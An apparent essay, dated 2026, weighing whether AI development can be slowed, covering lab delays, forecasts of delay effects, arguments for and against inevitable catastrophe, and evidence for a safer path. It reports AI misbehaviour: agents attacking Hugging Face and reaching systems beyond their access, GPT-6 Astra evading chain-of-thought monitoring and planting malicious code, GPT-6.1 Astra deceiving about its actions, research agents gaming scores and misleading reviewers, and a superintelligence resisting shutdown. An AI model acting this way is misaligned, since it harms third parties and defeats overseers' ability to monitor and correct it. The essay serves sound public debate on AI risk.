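Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic used the delay to work on safety and security. It was moving more than 100 employees to alignment, security and monitoring, on top of dozens it had already moved, mainly from the teams that train and run its models. It had also built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

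Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their essay the same day. They argued that people could lose control of even a well-aligned AI if it became too much smarter than humans. Companies should therefore agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities, and those limits would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up human control.

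OpenAI proposed measuring progress towards a limit with *perplexity*, combined with other tests. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts the next word of a text, and a lower score is better. If a model gives the correct word a probability of 1/8 every time, its perplexity is 8, as though it were guessing among eight equally likely words. Perplexity takes few resources to calculate, and models cannot easily reach the best possible score. But Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that Pachocki admitted it is difficult to compare between companies and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore stay within a perplexity limit while its models became more capable in other ways. The essay does not say where the first limit would be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

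Anthropic and OpenAI now say developers should have to show adequate safeguards before passing certain thresholds. Amodei wants the law to require this, whereas OpenAI's essay relies on agreement among companies.

### How much time do the delays buy?

The AI Futures Project, which wrote Plan A, has estimated the effect of these measures. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives results from the group's model of how AI speeds up AI research. The model's milestones include AI that can fully automate that research and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

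| Measure | How the model applies it | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Once, while other research continues | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day waiting period | Throughout the period in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development | About 2 weeks to automated AI research, 4 weeks to nearly all white-collar work |
| 60–90-day waiting period | From January 2027, to every small improvement | About 2 months, then 3.5–5 months |

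The pretraining delay got most of the headlines, but it postpones dangerous capabilities by only about 5% to 7% of its length, an estimate Lifland thinks is slightly too low. Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods while they wait, and the chips set aside for the run can presumably do other work. The model that Anthropic starts training in January should therefore be better than the one it would have started in November.

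A waiting period causes more delay because it slows the research itself, and does so again with each new model. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each new model makes research 1.5 times as fast as the last, and that the company must wait 14 days before using it. The work done during the wait would have taken a little over nine days with the new model. The company therefore loses nearly five days with each model, which adds up to two weeks after three models and four weeks after six.

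In its figures for 60 to 90 days, the AI Futures Project makes the generous assumption that the wait applies to every incremental improvement. Amodei's rule would cover only a model with "significantly greater capabilities" than earlier ones, so a company could weaken the rule by making many small improvements, each too minor to count as significant. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 only 69 days apart, so officials would often have to decide whether a new version needed its own wait.

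All of these numbers are medians of wide distributions, and they come from a model of something that has never happened. If AI helps research less than the AI Futures Project expects, a waiting period will delay AI progress by less, but there will be less acceleration to worry about. The estimates also don't cover the case where one company waits and its rivals don't. A dangerous capability arrives when the first company reaches it, so a voluntary delay by Anthropic could change that date by even less than two or three days.

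Lifland supports waiting periods and wants longer ones, but he thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years of slowdown. A two-month wait would be about 3% of a five-year delay. Amodei appears to believe that good engineering and a moderate slowdown in democratic countries can make the risk very small. If he's right, a few months might be enough, but neither man can yet show how long the safety work would take.

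The delays may have been worthwhile even if they barely slowed AI. A company that fixes 18,000 security problems before it trains a powerful model is safer than one that trains it first, whatever its rivals do. These precautions also make the model harder to steal, which matters because a thief probably wouldn't pause as the company did.

### Is a slowdown visible yet?

The measured trends show no sign of a slowdown. Epoch AI combines many benchmark results into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on November 9, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. That was five points above the previous record, held by GPT-6 Astra, which was released in early September. Epoch has put the trend since late 2024 at about 14 or 15 points a year, which would have added fewer than three points between the two releases. Epoch warns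 that Fable's score is a single data point.

Most of these pauses couldn't have shown up in the index. Even if a six-week delay held back the whole frontier by six weeks, it would lower the score by only about 1.7 points. A delay of two or three days would lower it by about a tenth of a point. By comparison, Epoch's recent change of method moved the scores of strong models by one point on average. The pretraining that Anthropic postponed in November was for a future model, so it could not have affected anything released in 2026. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the most likely to have lowered the record, but nobody outside the company knows what that model would have scored.

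The index also mostly covers public models, so its trend could flatten while development continues at full speed if companies keep their best models to themselves. METR's study is more informative because it included internal models. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's central estimate is that Anthropic's progress since October 2025 has been twice as fast as in the preceding year and a half, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with research. At twice the old pace, a company that stopped for six weeks would be back on its old schedule six weeks after it resumed.

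Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold its scaling policy calls "dramatic acceleration". Such policies were originally meant to make a company stop if it crossed a threshold without adequate safeguards. McCandlish promised a report on where the company stood.

A less alarming explanation for the acceleration is that Anthropic may have got the same one-time benefit as OpenAI, a year later. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist looked at each company's scores separately. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, when it began using reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length. Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. If AI's help with research had caused a second speed-up, the industry's leading edge might now be moving at four times its old rate, but it is moving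 at about twice that rate. This explanation would make runaway acceleration less likely, but it isn't evidence that anyone has slowed down.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam, a sceptic of forecasts of imminent superintelligence, compares benchmark trends with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He finds that the length of real research task OpenAI's systems can do with 80% reliability grew much more slowly from June to October than popular forecasts implied. That period includes both of OpenAI's pauses, but Naam's explanation is that real work is messier than benchmarks. Improvement was still rapid over a slightly longer period. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks its agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% between March and October.

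The supply of computing power hasn't slowed noticeably either. Bogaart and colleagues report that new AI capacity is doubling every nine months, with some hints of deceleration that are not statistically significant. OpenAI's documented work on safety and alignment did increase, by 77% between January and September, and it grew fastest after the July security failure.

### Why the companies did it

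The most favourable explanation is that the companies have changed course. They have given things up. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had probably lost much of a several-month lead by holding Mythos back from February to June. OpenAI shelved a finished model and lost first place on Epoch's index. Some of the people involved are also frightened. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%, and says the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. But these companies were still improving their models about as fast as ever, so any change of course has so far affected safety work and releases more than the speed of development.

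Critics see these pauses and promises as publicity. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of *regulatory capture*, meaning that it was using fear to get rules that would suit it. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, thought the company's leaders were sincere. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* argues more specifically that nobody outside Anthropic can check the delay it announced in November, because nobody outside saw the original training schedule. Anthropic had already mentioned the delay the month before, among the risks listed in the prospectus for its stock-market listing, and then presented it as safety leadership eleven days after the shares began trading, while the models it was selling that quarter came out on time.

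Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, adding nearly $200 billion to its value, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Investors evidently didn't think the six-week delay would cost much. But the rise is poor evidence that they liked the delay, because index funds had to buy the shares that day whatever Amodei wrote. Tech Trenches makes the same point, and accepts that the company probably did postpone something, since a false statement in a prospectus is a legal risk.

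The timing only loosely fits the charge that the companies were seeking publicity. Anthropic withheld Mythos months before the listing, and a company trying to impress investors would normally make its announcement before they bought shares. But securities law discourages promotion just before a listing, so the company may have had to wait. Publicity also doesn't explain why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, since doing so drew attention to a fault in its own product.

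A third possibility is that the companies are preparing for binding rules, and this fits the evidence best, at least for Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presents the voluntary measures as first steps towards following the law he proposes, and calls the 14-day wait an experiment. The employees likewise asked in their letter for tools to use later. Lifland thinks the waiting period is useful partly as practice, since a company that has tried it will know which uses of a model are hard to separate from capability research. A government could then copy a procedure that already worked.

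A company can prepare for rules and still want ones that suit it. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted in June that opponents would accuse Anthropic of trying to protect its dominance. Mandatory tests and audits could protect it, because a large company can afford them more easily than a small one. A waiting period would probably weaken it, since the company whose models contribute most to its research would lose the most. The case for OpenAI's sincerity is weaker. Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's co-author, says the company worked to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts, even as its leaders called for restraint.

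Anthropic chose to wait 14 days, which shows how long it was willing to wait without a law. Its chief executive thinks 60 to 90 days would be a sensible start for everybody, but a company that waited that long alone would lose ground to its rivals.

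## Does fast development make a bad outcome certain?

Suppose the companies' delays never add up to more than a few weeks and no government steps in. The fatalist still has to show that development at this speed ends badly, and that no change in technique or oversight would help much. The best-known argument for this is that developers will build a superintelligence they can't control and won't get a chance to correct the mistake.

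### No second try

Yudkowsky and Soares start from how developers make AI models. Developers take billions of numbers, random at first, and adjust them repeatedly until the model's outputs score well. Nobody writes a modern model's behaviour line by line. Developers can inspect the finished numbers, but mostly can't tell from them what the model's goals are.

Many different aims can produce the behaviour that training rewards. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution, which favoured ancestors who had more surviving children. We evolved a taste for sugar because it provided useful energy, but we later invented calorie-free sweeteners and contraception. A model trained to be helpful might likewise end up with an aim that merely accompanied helpfulness in training. The difference might not show until the model had new options.

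A superintelligence with almost any aim would benefit from having more energy and raw materials, and from not being switched off. People need the same resources and might try to switch it off. For these reasons, Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to kill everyone, even if it doesn't hate people.

Developers can only practise on systems too weak to take over. The first system strong enough to do so is also the first real test of whether their methods work on such a system, and if the methods fail, nobody will be able to try again. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can't bring back for repairs.

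Each step is plausible, but certainty requires all of them to hold almost without exception. Developers can inspect a model and retrain it if its preferences drift, however crudely, and nothing like that happened during human evolution. The last step also requires a sharp divide between weak and strong systems. If capabilities grow gradually, AI may cause smaller disasters that people can learn from. In July 2026, for example, hundreds of OpenAI's agents that were supposed to be taking a hacking test jointly attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. OpenAI tightened its controls afterwards. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that this was still practice on a weak system. Some gap always remains between the systems people practice on and the stronger ones that follow, and nobody knows whether alignment methods would still work on the stronger ones.

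### Will the safety work be too late?

Someone who thinks alignment is solvable may still doubt that researchers will solve it in time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worries that recursive self-improvement could advance AI faster than people can learn to understand and control it. He also fears that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm could hijack computers across the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Such a swarm would be as misaligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable.

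He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities would greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists what he would use the time for, including alignment, longer testing and *interpretability*, the study of what happens inside a model. He also thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because models were too weak then for researchers to learn much about these risks from them.

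Faster research isn't necessarily a problem if safety research speeds up equally. Suppose dangerous AI is four years away at today's speed, and the safety work needed to control it would take three. If AI makes both kinds of research four times as fast, the safety work still finishes first, but only three months before dangerous AI arrives. If AI makes capability research four times as fast and safety research only twice as fast, dangerous AI arrives after a year and the safety work finishes six months later.

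One reason to expect safety to lag behind AI development is that it is easier to check whether a model writes better code than whether it is honest. Another is that AI can't do much to speed up legislation. But the size of the lag depends partly on how much developers spend on safety, so they can reduce it by spending more, without slowing development.

### Losing control without a revolt

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could lose control of its future even if no AI ever rebelled. Economies and governments serve people tolerably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need people's work. In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to labour. A state that relies on taxes from workers has reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. If AI did nearly all the work, the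 state could rely on taxes from AI companies instead.

This can happen without anyone planning it. A firm that insists on human decisions loses business to one that lets AI decide faster. Workers stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which makes them easier to replace. AI companies use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture, and so win rules that let them grow further.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two ways this could end. In *relative disempowerment*, people stay comfortable but have less and less say in what the economy produces. In *absolute disempowerment*, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to meet basic needs, which could end in extinction. Either could happen even if every AI did what its owner asked, so aligning individual systems wouldn't be enough. Slowing down wouldn't be enough either, because the argument also applies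 to gradual progress. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

If labour's share fell from 60% of GDP to 10%, half of GDP would have to reach households in other ways, such as dividends or benefits, to keep their share of income the same. That would be an enormous political change, but people would still have their votes when wages began to fall. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume technological progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. That assumption is doubtful, because voters and neighbours started blocking data centre projects while AI was still far from replacing most workers. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI's influence over culture to make such resistance harder. They may be right, so gradual disempowerment is a serious possibility, but it isn't certain.

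### Amodei's dice

In his November essay, Amodei rejects the comparison of building AI to rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because he believes the right choices can make the risks very small. Whether someone can use a model to build a biological weapon depends on its safeguards, and whether people lose control of it depends on how carefully developers train it, how well they can see inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong.

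Amodei also expects companies to copy good practices from each other, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice.

A bad outcome is close to certain only if the risk from each new generation of models stays well above zero for long enough. Suppose each generation carries a 5% risk of a catastrophe nobody can reverse. After 20 generations, the total risk is 64%. If the risk instead starts at 5% and doubles with each generation, the total passes 90% after five. If it halves each time, the total never reaches 10%. Amodei thinks developers can push the risk per generation down, while Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to jump when AI becomes superintelligent.

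The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks Amodei asserts his optimism more than he argues for it. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but he considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate for what is coming. If he is right, a race to the top isn't worth the risk, because the company setting the example also speeds up everyone's progress towards superintelligence. This is a strong objection, because even if choices affect the risk, the best available ones might not make it small.

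Amodei had earlier called the idea that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz complains that Amodei uses the label "doomerism" to dismiss people who are merely much more worried than he is. Amodei's remark does apply to strict fatalists, who would have no reason to do the safety work that might prove them wrong.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that nothing about AI's future is inevitable, but doesn't trust the industry to regulate itself. He thinks regulation can change what companies find profitable, and that an unregulated race between a few of them is likely to lead to the worst outcomes.

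### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that fast progress in AI models means fast change in the world. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades. Companies have to turn a new capability into products, and customers have to reorganise their work around those products. This process is slowest where mistakes can kill people, as in medicine.

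Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that an AI can be safe without having exactly the right aims. People can limit what a system can access, monitor it, and build in ways to shut it down, as they do with other dangerous machinery. They expect that a system will have to work reliably on minor tasks before anyone trusts it with important ones, so a badly flawed system would usually fail early.

This is a good reply to anyone who assumes that a clever AI automatically becomes a powerful one. It works less well for an AI that behaves well only when people are watching, since it would pass the minor tests. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also reached systems they had not been given access to. But as Amodei notes, nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. That result is closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor would expect than to a takeover.

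### Can AI do the safety research?

Many people who expect fast progress hope that AI will do much of the safety research. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* raised this possibility and noted that models already help to develop their successors. Chen, Wen and Kirchner later tested the idea in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* on ten known failures, including deception, giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs, and obeying disguised harmful requests.

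For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They invented training methods and tried them on a small open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it). Each trial used about 30 minutes of training on one chip. The agents could see their scores on three to five benchmarks but not the test questions. The researchers kept another benchmark hidden from the agents.

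The best methods made all ten failures less common, without necessarily eliminating any of them. They also improved the hidden scores and still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. For deception, according to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one, compared with 20% for human researchers. They did less well on giving in to mistaken beliefs, where the full system closed 23% to 29% of the gap in runs that tested its components.

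For comparison, 28 experienced researchers had up to eight hours to propose methods for seven of the failures. The agents beat the researchers' best idea every time, and they cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour. But the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the agents' winning method was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so Chen and colleagues don't treat the comparison as a direct contest.

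The fixes may also have made the models worse at following instructions. All ten scored lower on this afterwards, five of them by 9.5 to 12 percentage points. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's abilities, but their check would miss a drop smaller than about 11 to 13 points. A monitor also caught cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. Mostly, the agent reran the same method to try to get a higher score by chance, but in eight cases it tried to mislead its reviewer. None of the 39 attempts was included in the reported results.

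A smaller experiment came closer to the problem developers will face: using a weaker model to align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an alignment audit, not far below the 72% scored by the version Anthropic released. However, the early version had already received some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 was trying to raise its score on that same audit.

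These results make it more likely that safety research can keep up, at least with failures people know how to measure, but nobody has benchmarks for failures that haven't appeared yet. Chen and colleagues also warn that harder failures might show up only in tasks lasting days, so alignment could still improve more slowly than capabilities.

### Better behaved, harder to monitor

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. In April, Chan took some comfort in how useful these chains of thought still were for monitoring models. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that the new model behaved better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but was substantially harder to monitor through its chain of thought.

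OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' tasks with each model, and an automated monitor looked for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without permission. It flagged Astra 34 times and Sol 73 times. In another test, the models were given extremely hard hacking problems and could also reach an easier, forbidden target. At maximum effort, Sol attacked the forbidden target 55.4% of the time and Astra never did.

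Astra could also do much more without writing its reasoning down. Transformer reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found Astra could solve maths problems this way that would take a human expert about half an hour. When OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI warned that if the trend continued in later models, the company would probably soon be much less confident that it could detect many kinds of misbehaviour.

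Astra's good scores are also hard to interpret because its output often included suspicions that it was being tested. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found these in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on the level of reasoning effort. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it found weren't substantial evidence either way.

AISI ran a different test, giving models difficult simulated hacking challenges and apparent internet access. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that Astra planted malicious code in outside software, which nobody had asked it to attack, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. In OpenAI's published results, out-of-scope behaviour fell from 60 of 499 runs to 2 of 500 when the instructions more explicitly ruled out using the internet. Astra may also have detected that the targets weren't real.

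So Astra looked safer than Sol on OpenAI's tests and more dangerous on AISI's. Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, said the sudden disappearance of specific misbehaviours looked like "whack-a-mole", as if OpenAI were fixing individual problems without changing the drives behind them. AISI's result is consistent with that suspicion but doesn't prove it.

OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it failed the company's own tests. It was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done, and it sometimes used outside tools without permission. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that it had also become less likely to give up on a task too soon. That persistence can make a model more useful but also harder to keep within its limits. OpenAI plans to keep the underlying model and reward it for better behaviour,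 according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. It is encouraging that OpenAI caught these problems before release, but the test results show that alignment can get worse from one version to the next.

### What the tests can't show

Developers mostly rate the danger of their own models. OpenAI decided that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for hacking, the highest in its safety framework. Apollo had only three days to test the model before release. In October 2025 Anthropic published a pilot report on the risk that its Claude Opus 4 would sabotage people's work in ways that contributed to a catastrophe. Anthropic called the risk "very low, but not completely negligible". METR reviewed the report and agreed with the conclusion, though not with all the reasoning.

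Such ratings are only as good as the tests behind them. After its models broke into other organisations' computers, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release audits hadn't indicated misalignment that severe. It has since added tests for that behaviour. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* also reports that teams of AI agents found more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents, so a good result for one agent may not hold for a team.

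A large sample doesn't solve this problem. In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified no data in 20,000 runs where the instructions explained the harm this would do. The true rate in that situation is probably below 0.015%. But the result is weak evidence about a different situation, and even weaker evidence about a more capable model with the option of taking over. Failures in today's models don't prove that a more powerful model will fail either, because developers may find better methods before they build it. Tests on current models can show whether a method works now, but not how a superintelligence would behave.

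### How likely do experts think catastrophe is?

In 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences or journals. About 15% of those invited took part, and different groups answered different questions. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 participants. 89 were *superforecasters*, people with excellent records of predicting world events, and the rest were mostly experts on particular risks.

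| Who answered | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Chance that AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Chance that people's inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome | 10% |
| AI experts in the tournament, 2022 | Chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, leaving fewer than 5,000 people alive | 3% |
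| Superforecasters, 2022 | The same | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the tournament, 2022 | Chance that AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, at some point before 2100 | 12% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | The same | 2.1% |

The researchers' answers can't all be taken at face value. Their median probability was higher for extinction or disempowerment through loss of control of AI than for extinction or disempowerment from AI in any way, which includes loss of control and so can't be less likely. The tournament's extinction question also left out disempowerment, which would cover much of what Kulveit and colleagues fear.

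These surveys are old by the standards of AI, and the forecasters underestimated its progress. Superforecasters in the tournament gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. This is a reason to distrust their forecasts of how fast AI will improve, but they could still be right that it won't kill everyone. Amodei, who follows the field closely, put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25% in September 2025.

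Many informed people put the chance of doom at 10% or less, which would be odd if the arguments for it were conclusive. Their low estimates don't show that AI is safe, because nobody knows whose judgement to trust. Someone who gives 10% weight to Yudkowsky's estimate of about 99% and 90% weight to the superforecasters' 0.38% would put the risk at about 10%.

Neither survey asked what would happen if AI development continued at its present pace, which is the scenario the fatalist's claim is about. Like most estimates of the chance of doom, the answers include a guess about whether anyone will slow AI down.

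## What would show that a safer path is still open?

People can check their guesses about whether anyone will slow AI down against what happens, but both sides often cite the same event as evidence. Amodei's November essay, for example, could be the start of a change of course, but Tech Trenches took it for marketing. An observation helps settle the argument only if its probability depends on whether a safer path is still open.

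Here, a path is *open* if some realistic combination of companies, governments and voters could still substantially reduce the risk, and *closed* if even all of them acting together could not change the outcome.

### Essays and regulators

The *likelihood ratio* of an observation is its probability if one hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the rival hypothesis is true. Multiplying the old odds by this ratio gives the new odds. Suppose someone starts at even odds, meaning they think there is a 50% chance that a safer path is open. The probabilities in the table are invented for illustration.

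| Observation | Probability if open | Probability if closed | Likelihood ratio | New chance of "open" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An executive publishes an essay calling for restraint | 80% | 70% | 1.14 | 53% |
| A regulator stops a training run against the company's wishes within a year | 30% | 2% | 15 | 94% |
| No regulator does so within a year | 70% | 98% | 0.71 | 42% |

An executive's essay about slowing the industry is weak evidence that a safer path is open, because he has reasons to write it whether or not he can slow the industry. If he could, he would want to explain how. If he couldn't, he might still want credit for trying, or rules that suited his company. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Amodei is very concerned about AI's dangers but was not concerned enough to delay Anthropic's stock-market listing. Delaying it would have been better evidence,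 because it would have cost the company something.

If the safer path is closed, we should almost never see a regulator stop a training run that a rich company wants to continue. The table lists the chance as 2% rather than zero because an official might stop one run without changing the overall risk much.

The large rise and the small fall balance out. On these numbers, a regulator has a 16% chance of stopping a run within the year, and the average of 94% and 42%, weighted by how likely each is, is still 50%. Anyone who expects next year's news to make them gloomier should therefore be gloomier now.

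Repeated evidence is weaker when it has a common cause. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) reports that leaders of all four companies asked for rules on the same day. Four independent essays would raise the chance that a safer path is still open from 50% to 63%, but these executives were reacting to the same events and to each other, so their essays should raise it by less.

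A second year without a regulator stopping a run would also add little to the first if both came before January 2029. President Trump can veto new laws until then, so both years would have much the same explanation. If each year were independent, two such years would lower the chance to 34%, and five would lower it to 16%.

### What to look for

| Observation | If a safer path is open | If it is closed | Position in December 2026 |
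|---|---|---|---|
| A leading company accepts a lasting loss of market position | It stays behind by choice for a year or more, and its investors and staff let it | It catches up within months, or its board replaces whoever chose to wait | OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra and lost first place, but has since released GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Rivals copy restraint instead of exploiting it | They adopt measures that cost them something | They copy cheap promises and use the delay to overtake | OpenAI copied Anthropic's promise on evaluators; Google kept releasing models |
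| A law stops a training run or a release | Officials refuse permission and the refusal holds | Officials collect reports and approve everything | No known case |
| The US and China agree a limit they can verify | Each lets the other inspect data centres or count chips | They agree on principles and keep racing | "Minimum guardrails" and an incident channel, but no known inspections |
| Capability growth falls below trend | It falls after people decide to slow down | It falls only if methods, chips or money run short | At or above trend |
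| Investment moves away from frontier training | Investors accept slower plans and stay with them | Investors return after each scare | Some AI infrastructure companies lost value in October, but Anthropic raised $81 billion in November |
| A safety method holds as models grow stronger | It works unchanged on several new generations | It works until models can get round it | Some fixes worked on larger models, but GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor |

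### Companies that give something up

OpenAI came closer than any other company in 2026 to accepting a real loss of position. In *AI #197*, thezvi calls OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra the latest frontier model. He found it more intelligent but less useful in many ways, and mostly kept using Claude Opus 5.5. So OpenAI lost ground in the autumn because of its caution, but was competing at the frontier again by December. This could mean that a safer path is still open, since a company was able to pause and fix a fault, or that competition forces any company that pauses to return quickly.

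A company can also fall behind because its research failed, then claim it was being cautious. To rule that out, it would have to announce the delay before anyone knew how its rivals were doing, and let outsiders check the original schedule. If its chief executive kept his job through a year in second or third place, that would show that investors can tolerate restraint, at least in one company.

Rivals have so far copied the easier kind of restraint. OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise on evaluators the same day, according to Constantin's *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (2026). It also responded to Anthropic's training delay within hours, but only with its proposal for shared limits, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). If OpenAI had delayed its own training, that would have been stronger evidence that a safer path is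 still open.

Google has kept releasing models. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's essay, counts four frontier Gemini 4 models released between mid-October and November 18. It also quotes Google's Logan Kilpatrick as saying in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. Google may have planned all those releases before anyone else slowed down, so they are weak evidence that it was exploiting its rivals' restraint. Evidence that it brought a launch forward because Anthropic had stopped training would be much stronger.

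The law may also discourage companies from copying each other. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes a case in which four consumers accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company) of illegally agreeing to slow AI. The complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including Altman's statement that OpenAI would not wait for the exemption from competition law that Amodei wanted. Constantin adds that nobody in Europe could grant such an exemption. As long as a joint slowdown might be illegal, the lack of one is weak evidence about whether the companies would agree to it. If Congress granted an exemption and they still did nothing, fatalists would have a better case.

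Rivals do cooperate when none of them has to give up a lead. According to thezvi, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle joined the US government in December to urge a rapid move to encryption that quantum computers can't break. This shows that they can act together quickly, but not whether they would give up an advantage to do so.

### Governments that refuse

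Enforcing an AI law would be stronger evidence that a safer path is open than passing one. thezvi points out that the leading companies already test their models, so a requirement to test them would change little unless somebody could act on a bad result. Congress might pass such a requirement whether or not a safer path was open. If an official refused a company permission and the company obeyed, that would be close to what happens with the regulator in the worked example.

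Voters have already beaten rich companies on a related issue. In November they passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Michigan voters also elected William Lawrence, who campaigned mainly against local data centres and called for a pause in AI development. These results are evidence against the idea that AI companies can always get their way by spending money, though no ballot measure has stopped a training run.

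Some business leaders also want the government to have stronger powers. Lau and colleagues report that Leadership Now Project, a business group, has called for the government to have authority to stop the deployment of catastrophically risky models. But David Sacks, a White House adviser, has again dismissed Amodei's plan as regulatory capture, so the president's support looks unlikely for now.

Talks with China have moved faster. In September, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. By November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Nine days later, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and agreed on what BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on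 "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) calls "minimum guardrails". They also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

None of the terms reported so far limits what either country may build or lets one inspect the other. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports Xi's wish that AI should always remain under human control, but a leader could express that wish while racing as fast as possible. Three days before the summit, the US tightened its limits on Chinese access to advanced chips. The talks are still slight evidence that a safer path is open, because two governments that couldn't discuss AI at all would be less likely to agree on inspections.

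A report on a possible pause, summarised by Fudan University in Shanghai, describes a more telling agreement in which well-resourced laboratories in several countries would stop together, on the same conditions, and others could verify that they had stopped.

### Slowdowns nobody chose

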